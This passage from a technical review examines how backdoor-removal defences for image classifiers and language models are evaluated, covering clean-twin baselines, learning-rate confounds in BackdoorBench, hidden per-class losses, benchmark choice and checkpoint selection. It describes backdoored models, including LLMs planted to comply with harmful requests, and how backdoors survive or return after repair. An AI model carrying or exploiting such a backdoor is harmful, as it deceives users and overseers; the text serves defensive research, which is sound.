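$$(1-p)\,c_t + p\,c_v.$$

Published tables give the loss in clean accuracy for $p = 1$, when the model certainly has a backdoor. On these figures, fine-pruning loses less accuracy than fine-tuning in that case, but fine-tuning loses less on average if the probability of a backdoor is below about 43%. Xu and colleagues found four statistically significant reversals of this kind on BadNets and none on the two other attacks they tested, so this ordering may not hold in other cases.

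A defender with a suspect model from someone else can't train an exact twin, but can substitute a clean model trained independently by the same recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, the estimates from this substitute were off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. That is accurate enough to detect a two-point loss of clean accuracy, but not the 0.13-point loss from fine-tuning. For the other four defences, the average error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, because their effect on a clean model varies a lot from one run to the next.

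### Why the difference is not the price of removal

Fine-tuning lowered the victim's clean accuracy by 0.88 points more than the twin's. Xu and colleagues decline to attribute this difference to removing the backdoor, because the victim and the twin started from different accuracies. Poisoning had already left the victim 2.06 points below the twin before any defence ran, and fine-tuning widened the gap to 2.94 points.

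Models that start with different clean accuracies can lose different amounts of accuracy to a defence even when there is no backdoor to remove. If a defence brought every model to exactly the same accuracy, the model that started lower would lose less, or even gain, and the difference in loss would be −2.06 points regardless of the backdoor's effect.

One study tested how much a gap in starting accuracy matters by deliberately weakening clean models. Some had wrong labels on 1% or 3% of their training data, and others were trained on only 90% or 75% of the data. None had a backdoor, so removing one could not explain any drop in accuracy. The study then applied fine-tuning and fine-pruning to these models and to their ordinary clean counterparts, and compared how much clean accuracy each lost.

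With wrong labels, the weaker models lost 0.28 points less than the twins when the starting gap was 0.38, and 0.65 less when it was 1.21. With missing data, they lost 0.01 and 0.25 points more than the twins at similar starting gaps. Fine-tuning on clean data can repair the damage from wrong labels but can't replace training examples the model never saw.

Extrapolating from the wrong-label models to a gap of 2.06 points suggests that the gap alone would produce a difference of −1.14 points, while extrapolating from the missing-data models suggests +0.41. The clean accuracy lost to removing the backdoor by fine-tuning would then be 2.02 points by the first correction and 0.47 by the second. The lower figure is better supported, because the poisoned models' gap survived the defence, as it did in the missing-data models. But each correction relies on only two measured gaps, both smaller than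 2.06 points, in one type of network. Xu and colleagues therefore report the victim's and the twin's accuracy losses side by side, without correcting the victim's.

### When a defence seems to improve the model

Some published tables show CA rising after a defence. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting used to train the victim model.

Training normally begins with a high learning rate and lowers it towards zero, which lets the model settle. BackdoorBench trains its victim models for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and by default lowers the learning rate smoothly over the whole run. Three of its sixteen attacks use a different schedule: WaNet, which warps images slightly; BPP, which reduces the number of colours; and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. Their configuration cuts the learning rate after epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but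 training stops at epoch 100, so none of the cuts takes effect. BackdoorBench kept the cut points from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

The three attacks therefore produce undertrained victim models. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, these models had the three lowest accuracies in 30 of the 31 combinations of network and poisoning rate on the benchmark's public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A repair that includes further training can then make up for the training they missed.

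To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of two attacks and changed nothing else. They gave WaNet the smoothly falling learning rate that BadNets normally has, and gave BadNets the schedule from WaNet, so that its learning rate never fell. They trained victims and clean twins in eleven full runs for each combination, then applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. The accuracies of the twins are in percent and the costs are in points, with a negative cost meaning a gain:

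| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's CA before | Twin's CA after fine-tuning | Cost of fine-tuning | Average cost of the three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50 | 93.49 | −1.99 | −1.84 |
| WaNet, changed | Falls | 94.18 | 93.67 | +0.51 | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls | 93.71 | 93.58 | +0.13 | +0.50 |
| BadNets, changed | Never falls | 91.09 | 93.38 | −2.29 | −2.08 |

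The change in clean accuracy switched between gain and loss for both attacks, and its direction followed the learning rate in 131 of the 132 combinations of defence and full run. The twins have no working backdoor, so removing a backdoor can't explain either the gains or the losses.

The third and fourth columns show why this happens. The four kinds of twin differ by as much as 3.1 points before fine-tuning, but by at most 0.3 points after it. Fine-tuning brought these models to an accuracy of about 93.5% wherever they started, so the drop in accuracy is roughly the starting accuracy minus 93.5, and models that start below that level gain accuracy.

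On the WaNet victims, the three defences appeared to raise CA by an average of 3.07 points with the supplied schedule. With the falling learning rate, the gain was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The schedule also affected ASR. The three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 attempts when the victim's learning rate had fallen during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not.

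The reversal also appeared with fine-tuning on a different network, VGG19-BN, and with BPP. For BPP, the average cost to the twin went from −2.01 to +0.87 points. In a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, the supplied 200-epoch run for WaNet does include the cuts. When Xu and colleagues stopped it at 100 epochs, the twin started 8.6 points lower and fine-tuning appeared to improve it by 6.1 points. With the full run, fine-tuning changed its accuracy by 0.01 points. They could not repeat the test on Input-Aware because even its near-clean models had too high an ASR to serve as twins.

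BackdoorBench's 2022 paper discloses the training cut points for WaNet and Input-Aware. A defender who receives an undertrained model does benefit from training it further, but much of the gain in clean accuracy would occur even without a backdoor. The gain is therefore not evidence that a removal method is harmless, and it makes little sense to compare it with the accuracy lost on a fully trained model backdoored by another attack.

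### Published claims that relied on these gains

Xu and colleagues found 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read in full the 48 that propose a defence against backdoors already planted. In two of the 48, a claim that the defence does not reduce clean accuracy depended on the undertrained victim models.

TSBD (2024) resets the weights most closely linked to the backdoor and then fine-tunes the model. Its paper reports that the defence raised average CA on CIFAR-10 from 91.34% to 91.70%. If the two attacks with undertrained victims are left out, average CA falls instead. When Xu and colleagues ran the published code on clean twins of WaNet, CA rose by 1.11 points with the supplied schedule but dropped by 2.59 points with the falling learning rate.

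CGD (2025), which uses the image-and-text model CLIP to guide the defence, claims a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. In the same test, CGD raised the twin's CA by 2.43 points with the supplied schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points with the other schedule. The twin with the supplied schedule gained 66% as much as the victim under CGD and 38% as much under TSBD. This suggests that undertraining accounts for much of the apparent improvement, though the rest could depend on how poisoning and undertraining combine.

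In a third paper, on the defence PDB (2024), the average CA on Tiny ImageNet rose only because it included WaNet and BPP. Xu and colleagues didn't rerun PDB, so they call this link a correlation. None of the 48 papers mentions that the victims are undertrained. One person read all the papers, and no second reader checked the judgements.

A low starting CA affects only some claims. Within one attack, every defence starts from the same victim model, so the low start adds the same amount to each score and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when a paper compares a defence with "no defence", averages over attacks, or uses a benchmark score such as the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which counts an apparent gain in CA as zero loss.

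### Predictions that failed

Before running the experiments, Xu and colleagues recorded many of their predictions in dated files that they hosted themselves. Their central prediction, that the schedule would determine whether the defence lowered or raised clean accuracy, held at poisoning rates of 10% and 5%. At 1%, most of the victim models never acquired a working backdoor, and the researchers counted all four predictions for that rate as failures.

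They also expected fine-tuning to bring any weakened model to the same level. They weakened models in three other ways: using SIG, an attack that itself damages accuracy; training for only 30 epochs; and using a poisoning rate of 20%. The defences again appeared to improve the weakened models, but did not bring them to the predicted level. I-BAU had no stable level even in the original experiments. "Starting accuracy minus a constant" therefore describes fine-tuning and NAD well on one network, but is a poor rule for defences in general.

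They predicted that raising the BadNets poisoning rate from 5% to 20% would increase the reported drop in clean accuracy, but the drop became smaller for all eight defences. In hindsight this makes sense, because heavier poisoning lowers the victim model's starting accuracy. They then predicted that the drop would also become smaller for Blended and for LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, but it did not in any of the four cases they tested. The poisoning rate clearly affects the reported drop, but nobody can yet predict in which direction.

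### How much clean data the defender has

The number of clean examples available for a repair can change its cost more than the choice of defence does. Xu and colleagues ran two repairs on ten clean twins and varied only the amount of clean data, as a share of the training set. They ran the same repairs on the matching victims to see whether the backdoor was gone, which they defined as an ASR of 5% or less:

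| Clean data | Fine-pruning: cost to twin | Fine-tuning: cost to twin | Victims cleared by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning deleted the same share of the network each time, 30% of the channels in most layers. Retraining on a little clean data did not restore the clean accuracy lost to pruning, but retraining on all of the clean data restored almost all of it. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from nearly every model regardless of how much clean data it used, so the extra data improved clean accuracy without making the defence less effective.

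Fine-tuning showed a different pattern. With 1% of the data, it barely lowered CA because it barely changed the model, and every backdoor survived. More data meant more training steps, which at first lowered CA and only later restored it. A small drop in CA after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the repair was too weak.

The drops in clean accuracy for fine-pruning, from 0.28 to 3.79 points, cover almost the whole range that the original papers on five well-known defences report for their own methods, apart from one that reports a gain. Those papers did not all use the same share of the training data. ANP's main results use 1%, NAD's use 5% and Neural Cleanse's use 10%. This difference alone might explain why one paper reports a drop of one point and another reports three.

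The defender's clean data must also be drawn independently of the poisoned data. In an early version of their code, Xu and colleagues accidentally gave the defender correctly labelled copies of the images that the attacker had poisoned. With this unrealistic help, the defences removed the backdoor in 47 of 48 attempts. After the researchers drew the two sets separately and reran everything, the defences removed it in 37 of 48. The average difference between the victim's and the twin's loss of clean accuracy also fell from 1.05 points to 0.02.

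For language models, which clean examples are used can matter more than how many. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a clean version of Qwen2.5-7B on between 250 and 4,000 clean examples. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no trend as the number of examples increased. They trained only one model for each number of examples, and some of the training runs were unstable.

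They then tested Fine-mixing, which blends the backdoored weights with the original pre-trained ones and fine-tunes the result. They used three different sets of 2,000 clean examples from the same collection and kept every other setting the same. The defence removed the backdoor each time, but the victim's clean accuracy rose by 0.45 points with the first set, fell by 8.60 with the second and rose by 0.70 with the third. The clean twin's accuracy fell by 3.70, 4.50 and 0.60 points respectively. A paper that used only one set could have reported either no loss of accuracy or a large one.

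### What the average over classes hides

Even a well-chosen reference model gives only an overall figure. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, looked at what happens to each class. For class $c$, let $A_c$ be the share of clean images of that class that the model classifies correctly. The change after a repair is

$$R_c = A_c(\text{after}) - A_c(\text{before}),$$

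and the class-wise preservation loss counts only the decreases:

$$D_c = \max(0, -R_c).$$

If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test set, the change in overall CA is

$$\Delta\text{CA} = \sum_{c} w_c R_c.$$

This average can hide a loss in two ways. One is dilution. With $C$ classes of equal size, if one class loses $\delta$ points and the others do not change,

$$\Delta\text{CA} = -\frac{\delta}{C}.$$

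A loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall CA by 5 points when there are ten classes, but by only half a point when there are 100. The other is compensation. If one class loses $\delta$ and another gains $\delta$,

$$\Delta\text{CA} = \frac{-\delta + \delta}{C} = 0,$$

and the overall figure is the same as if nothing had happened.

Song and colleagues summarise the losses by the worst-class loss, which is the largest $D_c$, and the tail loss, which is the average $D_c$ over the worst-hit fifth of classes (20 classes in CIFAR-100). The tail loss helps distinguish a repair that ruins one class from one that damages many.

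They designed the study to make each repair look as good as possible by the usual measures. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs, and attacked each with BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware. The six repairs were fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, a recent method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. They ran each repair three times, with a different 5% of the training data as clean examples each time.

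A repair can be stopped at different points or applied at different strengths, so they saved several versions from each run. They discarded versions with an ASR above 10% and chose the one with the highest overall CA from the rest. They looked at individual classes only after making this choice. Fine-tuning and NAD never got ASR low enough against Input-Aware, which left 48 combinations of data set, attack and repair.

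The most extreme result came from ANP against BadNets on CIFAR-100. ANP reduced ASR to 5.7% and overall CA by 1.91 points, which many papers would describe as a small drop, but one class lost 52 points. Averaging over 100 classes diluted that loss to 0.52 of the 1.91 points. The worst-hit fifth of classes lost an average of 12.4 points, enough to lower overall CA by about 2.5 points, so gains in other classes must have compensated for at least 0.6 points.

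D3 gave a clearer example of compensation. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-100, one class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of the three runs, even though D3 raised overall CA by 0.72 points and cut ASR to 0.05%. The repair looks ideal on those two usual measures alone.

In the ANP example, the class that lost 52 points was the target class. Hsieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning a backdoor can particularly harm the target class. Some of the neurons that carry the backdoor may also help the model recognise real examples of that class, which could explain the harm. But checking only the target class would miss most of the serious losses. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the target class was not the worst hit in any run. It was the worst hit in every run in only five, all of which used ANP. On traffic signs attacked with WaNet, the target class lost nothing under any of the six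 repairs, while some other class lost between 5 and 16 points.

The worst-hit classes also vary from one repair to another, so there is no fixed set to watch. Song and colleagues identified the fifth of classes that each repair hurt most, then compared these sets for each pair of repairs by dividing the number of classes in both sets by the number in either. The median was 0.22. Two fifths chosen at random from 100 classes would score about 0.11, so the sets overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, but too little to predict one repair's losses from another's.

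The pattern held with other target classes and other network designs. It also held for two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, although the size of the accuracy loss varied widely. After one attack, RNP, a repair that finds backdoor neurons by making the model unlearn and then relearn its task, lowered overall CA by 2.05 points and the worst class's accuracy by 13.8 points. After the other, overall CA hardly changed and the worst class's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

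Small worst-class losses on CIFAR-100 can arise by chance, because each class has only 100 test images and the worst-class loss is the largest of 100 losses. Suppose a harmless repair changes, on average, 10% of the predictions in each class from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. No class's expected accuracy falls, but chance variation would still produce a worst-class loss of about 11 points. Several of the reported losses on CIFAR-100, such as 9 points for fine-tuning against WaNet, are no larger than that. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large to be explained this way. Song and colleagues did not run the repairs on clean twins, which would show how large the worst-class loss is without a backdoor, much as a clean model's ASR gives a baseline for attack success.

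### Choosing clean benchmarks for language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so researchers measure its clean performance with benchmarks, and their choice of benchmarks determines which losses they can detect. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, which sometimes disabled other backdoors too. They checked for damage to the models with three benchmarks: HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage; ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions; and MMLU.

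As a control, they gave the backdoored model the same amount of further training on ordinary text, without any trigger examples. The backdoors still worked afterwards, so further training alone can't explain why they disappeared under the defence. The control also shows how much of any loss in capability comes from further training, and Xu and colleagues note that the paper attributes its drop to this training. Comparison with a clean twin measures something different, because it keeps the defence the same and changes the model.

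An exploratory test by Xu and colleagues suggests that retraining can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Over eight full runs on Qwen2.5-7B, two repairs lowered the victims' MMLU scores by an average of 11.5 points. The victims lost only 1.4 points more than their clean twins, so most of the loss would have occurred without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues had to use strong settings because weaker ones left the backdoor in place, and they do not base any of their main claims on this test.

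All three of Bouger and colleagues' benchmarks test knowledge or common sense with multiple-choice questions. A model can keep its scores on such tests and still change in other ways. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned only on clean data. Some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. None of the benchmark questions contained a trigger.

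Most of the differences were close to zero on HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. But on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. An evaluation limited to HellaSwag and ARC, which includes ARC-Easy, would have found the models nearly unchanged.

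The swings on TruthfulQA went in both directions, so averaging over models could cancel them out, just as gains and losses cancel out between classes. Averaging TruthfulQA with the other three benchmarks would also dilute the swings. Each benchmark therefore needs its own result for each model.

Hughes and colleagues found another change that tests of knowledge would miss. Their backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak, meaning that ordinary tricks unrelated to the planted trigger could get them to answer harmful requests. Many of the thousands of random words and word fragments that the researchers tried adding to such requests also worked. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list.

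These experiments measured the effect of planting a backdoor, and nobody has yet shown that repairs cause swings of the same size. But repairs also fine-tune the model, often on a small and narrow set of examples, so they could change its behaviour in similar ways. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the clean tests should include untriggered harmful requests, to measure the false trigger rate, and harmless requests that a damaged model might wrongly refuse.

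Detecting a small change in accuracy also requires a large enough test set. With 2,000 MMLU questions, the standard error of a single score is about one percentage point. Testing the model on the same questions before and after the repair makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores.

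## How the two numbers move over training, and which checkpoint to report

A model's clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) change with every epoch of training, so a published pair of numbers describes only one checkpoint, or saved version of the model. That checkpoint depends on how many epochs the victim model was trained on poisoned data and how many epochs of repair followed. Changing either epoch count can change the result from a working defence to a failed one.

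### Whether a model learns the task or the backdoor first

Image classifiers trained from scratch usually learn the backdoor first. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. Poisoned images are labelled as the target class, so a loss near zero means the model already assigns them to that class. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features.

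Clean accuracy takes much longer to reach its final level. When Xu and colleagues trained near-clean CIFAR-10 models for 30 epochs instead of 100, the models were 4.41 points less accurate. That was a different network, but the two results together suggest that stopping early is a poor defence for such models, because it would lower accuracy by several points and leave the backdoor in place.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, which show how each training example pushes the model's weights. Poisoned examples all push towards the same class, so their pushes largely add up, while clean examples push towards different classes and partly cancel out. The pushes from poisoned examples were also larger, probably because the model has to put pictures of very different objects in one class. When the attacker poisons only 0.1% of the data, the pushes still point the same way but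 are too few to dominate training. This matches the loss curves, in which the model learned poisoned images faster at higher poisoning rates and with stronger triggers.

BadNets was an exception in some of Wu and colleagues' runs, where the loss fell more slowly on images with the BadNets patch than on clean ones, although the ASR was high by the end. They suspect data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and similar changes to the training images), which could move a small corner patch or cut it off. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where the model learned BadNets quickly, the researchers had switched augmentation off because it weakens backdoors. The explanation fits both results, but the networks differed too. Training the same network with and without augmentation would settle the question.

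The learning order matters for the ABL defence because it sets aside the examples with the lowest early loss for the model to unlearn. Wu and colleagues tried ABL on LC, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 examples it set aside were poisoned, but at 5% all 500 were clean, so the model had no poisoned examples to unlearn and the backdoor survived.

### Why language models can learn the task first

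Pre-trained language models can learn the clean task before the backdoor. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on poisoned film reviews and measured CA and ASR at regular intervals. CA rose before ASR. They call the period before ASR rises the moderate-fitting stage and propose ending training there.

They also trained separate models for different numbers of epochs. These are the results for two triggers, as CA / ASR in percent:

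| Epochs of poisoned training | Added sentence | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 61.8 |
| 2 | 93.0 / 87.0 | 94.0 / 72.2 |
| 10 | 94.9 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 86.2 |
| 15 | 94.6 / 100.0 | 94.3 / 87.3 |

After one epoch, the added sentence triggers the backdoor on about a third of reviews, and the model is four points below its best CA. There is little time to stop early, because a second epoch adds 2.3 points of CA and 51.8 points of ASR. A defender can see only the gain in CA, which looks like a good reason to continue training.

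CA is also a poor guide to how far the backdoor has developed. With the added sentence, CA was 93.03% both after two epochs of training and after ten epochs at a fifth of the learning rate, but ASR was 86.95% in the shorter run and 94.08% in the longer one.

The figures for biblical style are harder to interpret because they are raw ASRs, and this style had a floor of 80% for BERT in Shen and colleagues' tests. Some of the 61.8% after one epoch could therefore be due to the rewriting rather than the backdoor.

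Zhu and colleagues attribute this order to the model learning patterns that most examples share before it learns the rarer link between trigger and target. To test this without a backdoor, they mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model to classify both. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on the reviews and by 8.9 points on the news.

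If that is right, limiting how much the model can change should work as well as stopping early. Zhu and colleagues kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained a small add-on whose settings all passed through a bottleneck of a few numbers. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 reduced the ASR of an inserted-word attack from 97.2% to 8.1%, while CA fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. However, for news articles rewritten into a particular sentence structure, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced ASR by much. Zhu and colleagues think the rewriting changed those articles so heavily that the trigger was easy to learn.

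These results seem to contradict *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, so Zhu and colleagues also tested images. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. With a patch as the trigger, the network had a high CA and a low ASR for the first few epochs, like the language model. With a pattern blended into the whole image, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate prevented the backdoor. So whether a model learns the ordinary task before the backdoor depends on more than whether the data is text or images. A pre-trained model has a head start on the ordinary task because it already has useful features, and a low learning rate prolongs it. But if the trigger changes the whole input, the model can still learn the backdoor almost at once.

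### What happens when poisoned training continues

Once both numbers are high, more training can lower CA while ASR stays up. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in models that take images and text together, plots results for up to five epochs at a poisoning rate of about 1%. A trigger combining an unusual word with a patch of noise in the image reached an ASR close to 100% after one epoch for almost all of the five behaviours tested. The word alone worked about as well as the combination, while the patch alone did almost nothing, and extra epochs did not change this. Training for too long made the models overfit the poisoned examples and perform worse at ordinary tasks.

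For a trigger consisting only of the patch, whether the attack appeared to work could depend on the number of training epochs. The benchmark's main results for LLaVA-1.5, one of its two models, come from two epochs of training, after which the patch had an ASR of 0% when the target behaviour was a fixed refusal. In the longer runs, ASR rose over the first few epochs, and the model learned to link the patch to text-based behaviours such as the refusal. Behaviours that depend on what the image shows, such as calling a car a banana, remained unreliable even with more training.

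The shape of these curves also depends on the clean benchmark. After two epochs of fine-tuning, LLaVA's score for captioning images had risen from 106 to about 126, but its score for answering questions about images had fallen from 76.7 to about 75. A curve based on captions alone would therefore show the model improving while it acquired a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* warns that the captioning score is sensitive to the format and style of the answers.

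A curve with one point per epoch also may not show which number rose first. An epoch in this benchmark covers about 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, so both numbers may already be near their maximum at the first point. Epochs are not comparable between studies either, because the number of training steps in an epoch depends on the data set size and the batch size.

The right victim checkpoint for an evaluation depends on who would choose it in practice. Someone who trains on downloaded data can't see ASR and will probably keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. An attacker who supplies a finished model can measure both numbers and pick a checkpoint where both are high. A paper should use the checkpoint that the person in its scenario would choose, and report the epoch as well as the CA and ASR before any repair.

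### How a repair can lower ASR without lowering CA

A simplified model helps to explain how the two numbers move during a repair. For a clean input $x$, let $m(x)$ be the score the model gives the true class minus the score it gives the target class. Suppose that adding the trigger raises the target's score by $k$. If we ignore all other classes,

$$\text{CA} \approx \Pr[m(x) > 0], \qquad \text{ASR} \approx \Pr[m(x) < k].$$

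Suppose the margins $m(x)$ are spread evenly between 3 and 7, and $k$ is 8. The model classifies every clean input correctly, and the trigger works on all of them. If a repair reduces $k$ to 2.5 without changing the margins, ASR drops to zero and CA stays the same, but the trigger keeps almost a third of its original effect. If later training raises $k$ to 4, the trigger works again on a quarter of inputs, and CA is still unchanged.

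In a real repair, the margins change too. Large training steps can damage features that the model uses for both clean and triggered inputs, so CA and ASR fall together. Further training on clean data rebuilds the features needed for the ordinary task, and CA recovers. ASR stays low if those features contribute little to the trigger's effect. If the trigger depends on some of them, such as detectors for edges or bright spots, rebuilding them can bring back part of $k$, and ASR rises again. Clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly penalise a large $k$.

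Fine-tuning can also leave both numbers almost unchanged. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the logit of an example's correct class has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that class. The magnitude is 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A model that already fits the defender's clean examples therefore gets only small gradients from them.

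Wu and colleagues found evidence of this with the LC attack, where the more heavily poisoned model was easier to repair. At a 5% poisoning rate, the victim model already classified 99% of the defender's clean examples correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed the activity of its neurons. At 10%, the victim model classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' activity much more and weakened the backdoor.

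### How clean accuracy changes during fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues measured how CA depends on the length of fine-tuning, using 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. A quirk of BackdoorBench's code makes the results easy to read as a curve. Every run follows the learning-rate schedule of a 100-epoch run, so a five-epoch repair is the same as the start of a longer one. These are the average accuracies of clean twins, in percent, at a learning rate of 0.01:

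| Epochs of fine-tuning | WaNet twin, undertrained | WaNet twin, fully trained | BadNets twin, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.45 | 94.23 | 93.69 |
| 5 | 92.97 | 93.19 | 93.61 |
| 10 | 93.32 | 93.34 | 93.60 |
| 20 | 93.41 | 93.56 | 93.53 |
| 50 | 93.43 | 93.64 | 93.56 |
| 100 | 93.46 | 93.67 | 93.57 |

The fully trained WaNet twin loses 1.04 points of accuracy in the first five epochs of repair, then regains almost half of that by epoch 100. The measured loss from the same repair on the same model is therefore 1.04 or 0.56 points, depending on when the repair stops. The undertrained twin gains accuracy instead, with three quarters of the gain coming in the first five epochs.

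The learning rate matters more than the number of epochs. At a rate of 0.0001, five epochs did not lower the BadNets twin's accuracy, but they also did not remove the backdoor from any of the 20 victims.

The learning rate also determines how quickly a repair erases differences in starting accuracy. At a rate of 0.01, the gap of about three points between the four kinds of twin shrank to 0.71 points after five epochs. At 0.0001, it was still 1.39 points after 50 epochs. A full repair did not close the gap as well on another network, VGG19-BN, where the fully trained WaNet twins began about three points above the undertrained ones and finished 1.3 points below them.

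As training continues at a high enough learning rate, the final model depends less on its starting weights and more on the repair data. In that sense, long fine-tuning on enough clean data approaches retraining. This is why fine-tuning removed every backdoor when Xu and colleagues used all of the clean training data, and none when they used 1%. But a defender with that much clean data could train a new model instead, so fine-tuning only saves computing time. With little clean data, long training makes the model fit those few examples and can fall well short of retraining on a full data set.

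### One repair, six different results

The next table is an invented example of a repair that passes through all of these stages. The numbers are not measurements. The victim starts with a CA of 92.0% and an ASR of 99.0%:

| Epochs of repair | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 91.9 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 90.2 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 88.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 90.4 | 7.0 |
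| 30 | 90.9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 91.2 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 91.5 | 19.0 |

At first, ASR falls while CA holds. Both then fall until epoch 5, after which CA recovers and the backdoor partly returns. Here are the results that six stopping rules would produce from this one repair, leaving out epoch 0:

| Rule | Needs the trigger? | Epoch chosen | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | No | 100 | 91.5 | 19.0 |
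| Highest CA | No | 1 | 91.9 | 83.0 |
| Lowest ASR | Yes | 5 | 86.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest CA with ASR under 10% | Yes | 30 | 90.9 | 9.5 |
| Lowest ASR with at most 2 points of CA lost | Yes | 20 | 90.4 | 7.0 |
| Lowest ASR with at most 5 points of CA lost | Yes | 10 | 89.0 | 3.5 |

The reported ASR could be anything from 1.5% to 83%, depending on the checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest CA gives the worst protection, because the repair has had the least effect there. Choosing the lowest ASR instead lowers CA by six points, and part of that loss brings only a small reduction in ASR. For example, moving from epoch 10 to epoch 5 would lower ASR by two points and CA by three.

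The limits in these rules are arbitrary. An ASR of 9.9% passes a 10% limit and 10.1% fails it, although the difference could easily come from the choice of test inputs. A limit also affects which results papers report. Under the 10% rule, researchers have no incentive to lower a method's ASR from 9.5% to 3.5% if doing so reduces CA at all. Song and colleagues used the 10% rule in their study of individual classes.

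"A permitted loss of 2%" is also ambiguous. It can mean two percentage points, or 2% of the model's accuracy before the repair, which is 1.84 points here. The two meanings differ more when the permitted loss is larger or the original accuracy is lower. A relative loss of 10% is 9.2 points for this model, but only 5.8 points for a model with a CA of 58%.

Choosing checkpoints by different rules for different methods makes a comparison meaningless. If a paper reported this repair at its last epoch as a baseline, and again as a new method at its best checkpoint inside a two-point budget, ASR would appear to fall from 19.0% to 7.0%. Giving every method the same number of epochs doesn't fully solve the problem, because one method may reach its best point at epoch 5 and another at epoch 50. Printing each method's whole curve lets readers apply one rule to all of them.

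Selecting the lowest measured ASR also makes the reported figure slightly too low. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 5%, and a researcher measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 triggered inputs. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 3.9% on average. Using the same inputs for every checkpoint makes the errors more alike and the bias smaller. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of triggered inputs and reporting ASR on another.

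### Choosing a checkpoint without the trigger

Four of the six rules need the trigger, which a defender in the field does not have. Separate test inputs do not solve this larger problem. The defender can measure CA after each epoch and stop before it first drops by more than a fixed budget, much as the original fine-pruning method did when it deleted neurons. In the invented example, a two-point budget would end the repair at epoch 2, with an ASR of 38.0%. With the trigger, the same budget led to epoch 20 and an ASR of 7.0%. With a five-point budget, the defender would stop at epoch 3 with an ASR of 9.0%, against 3.5% with the trigger.

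The same problem arises with any setting that controls the strength of a repair. Wu and colleagues found that the thresholds in pruning defences strongly affect both CA and ASR. In NAD, too much weight on imitating the teacher model greatly reduced CA, and too little left the Blended backdoor in place. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the best ASR has used the trigger to configure the defence, even if the method itself never uses it.

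Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection on ANP. BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries a range of pruning thresholds, rejects any that lose more than 10% of the model's accuracy, and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set. They reanalysed the saved results with a rule that a defender could follow, which was to prune as much as the same accuracy budget allows. These are the costs to the clean twins, in points of CA:

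| Attack | Threshold chosen using ASR | Threshold chosen without ASR | Victims cleared under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
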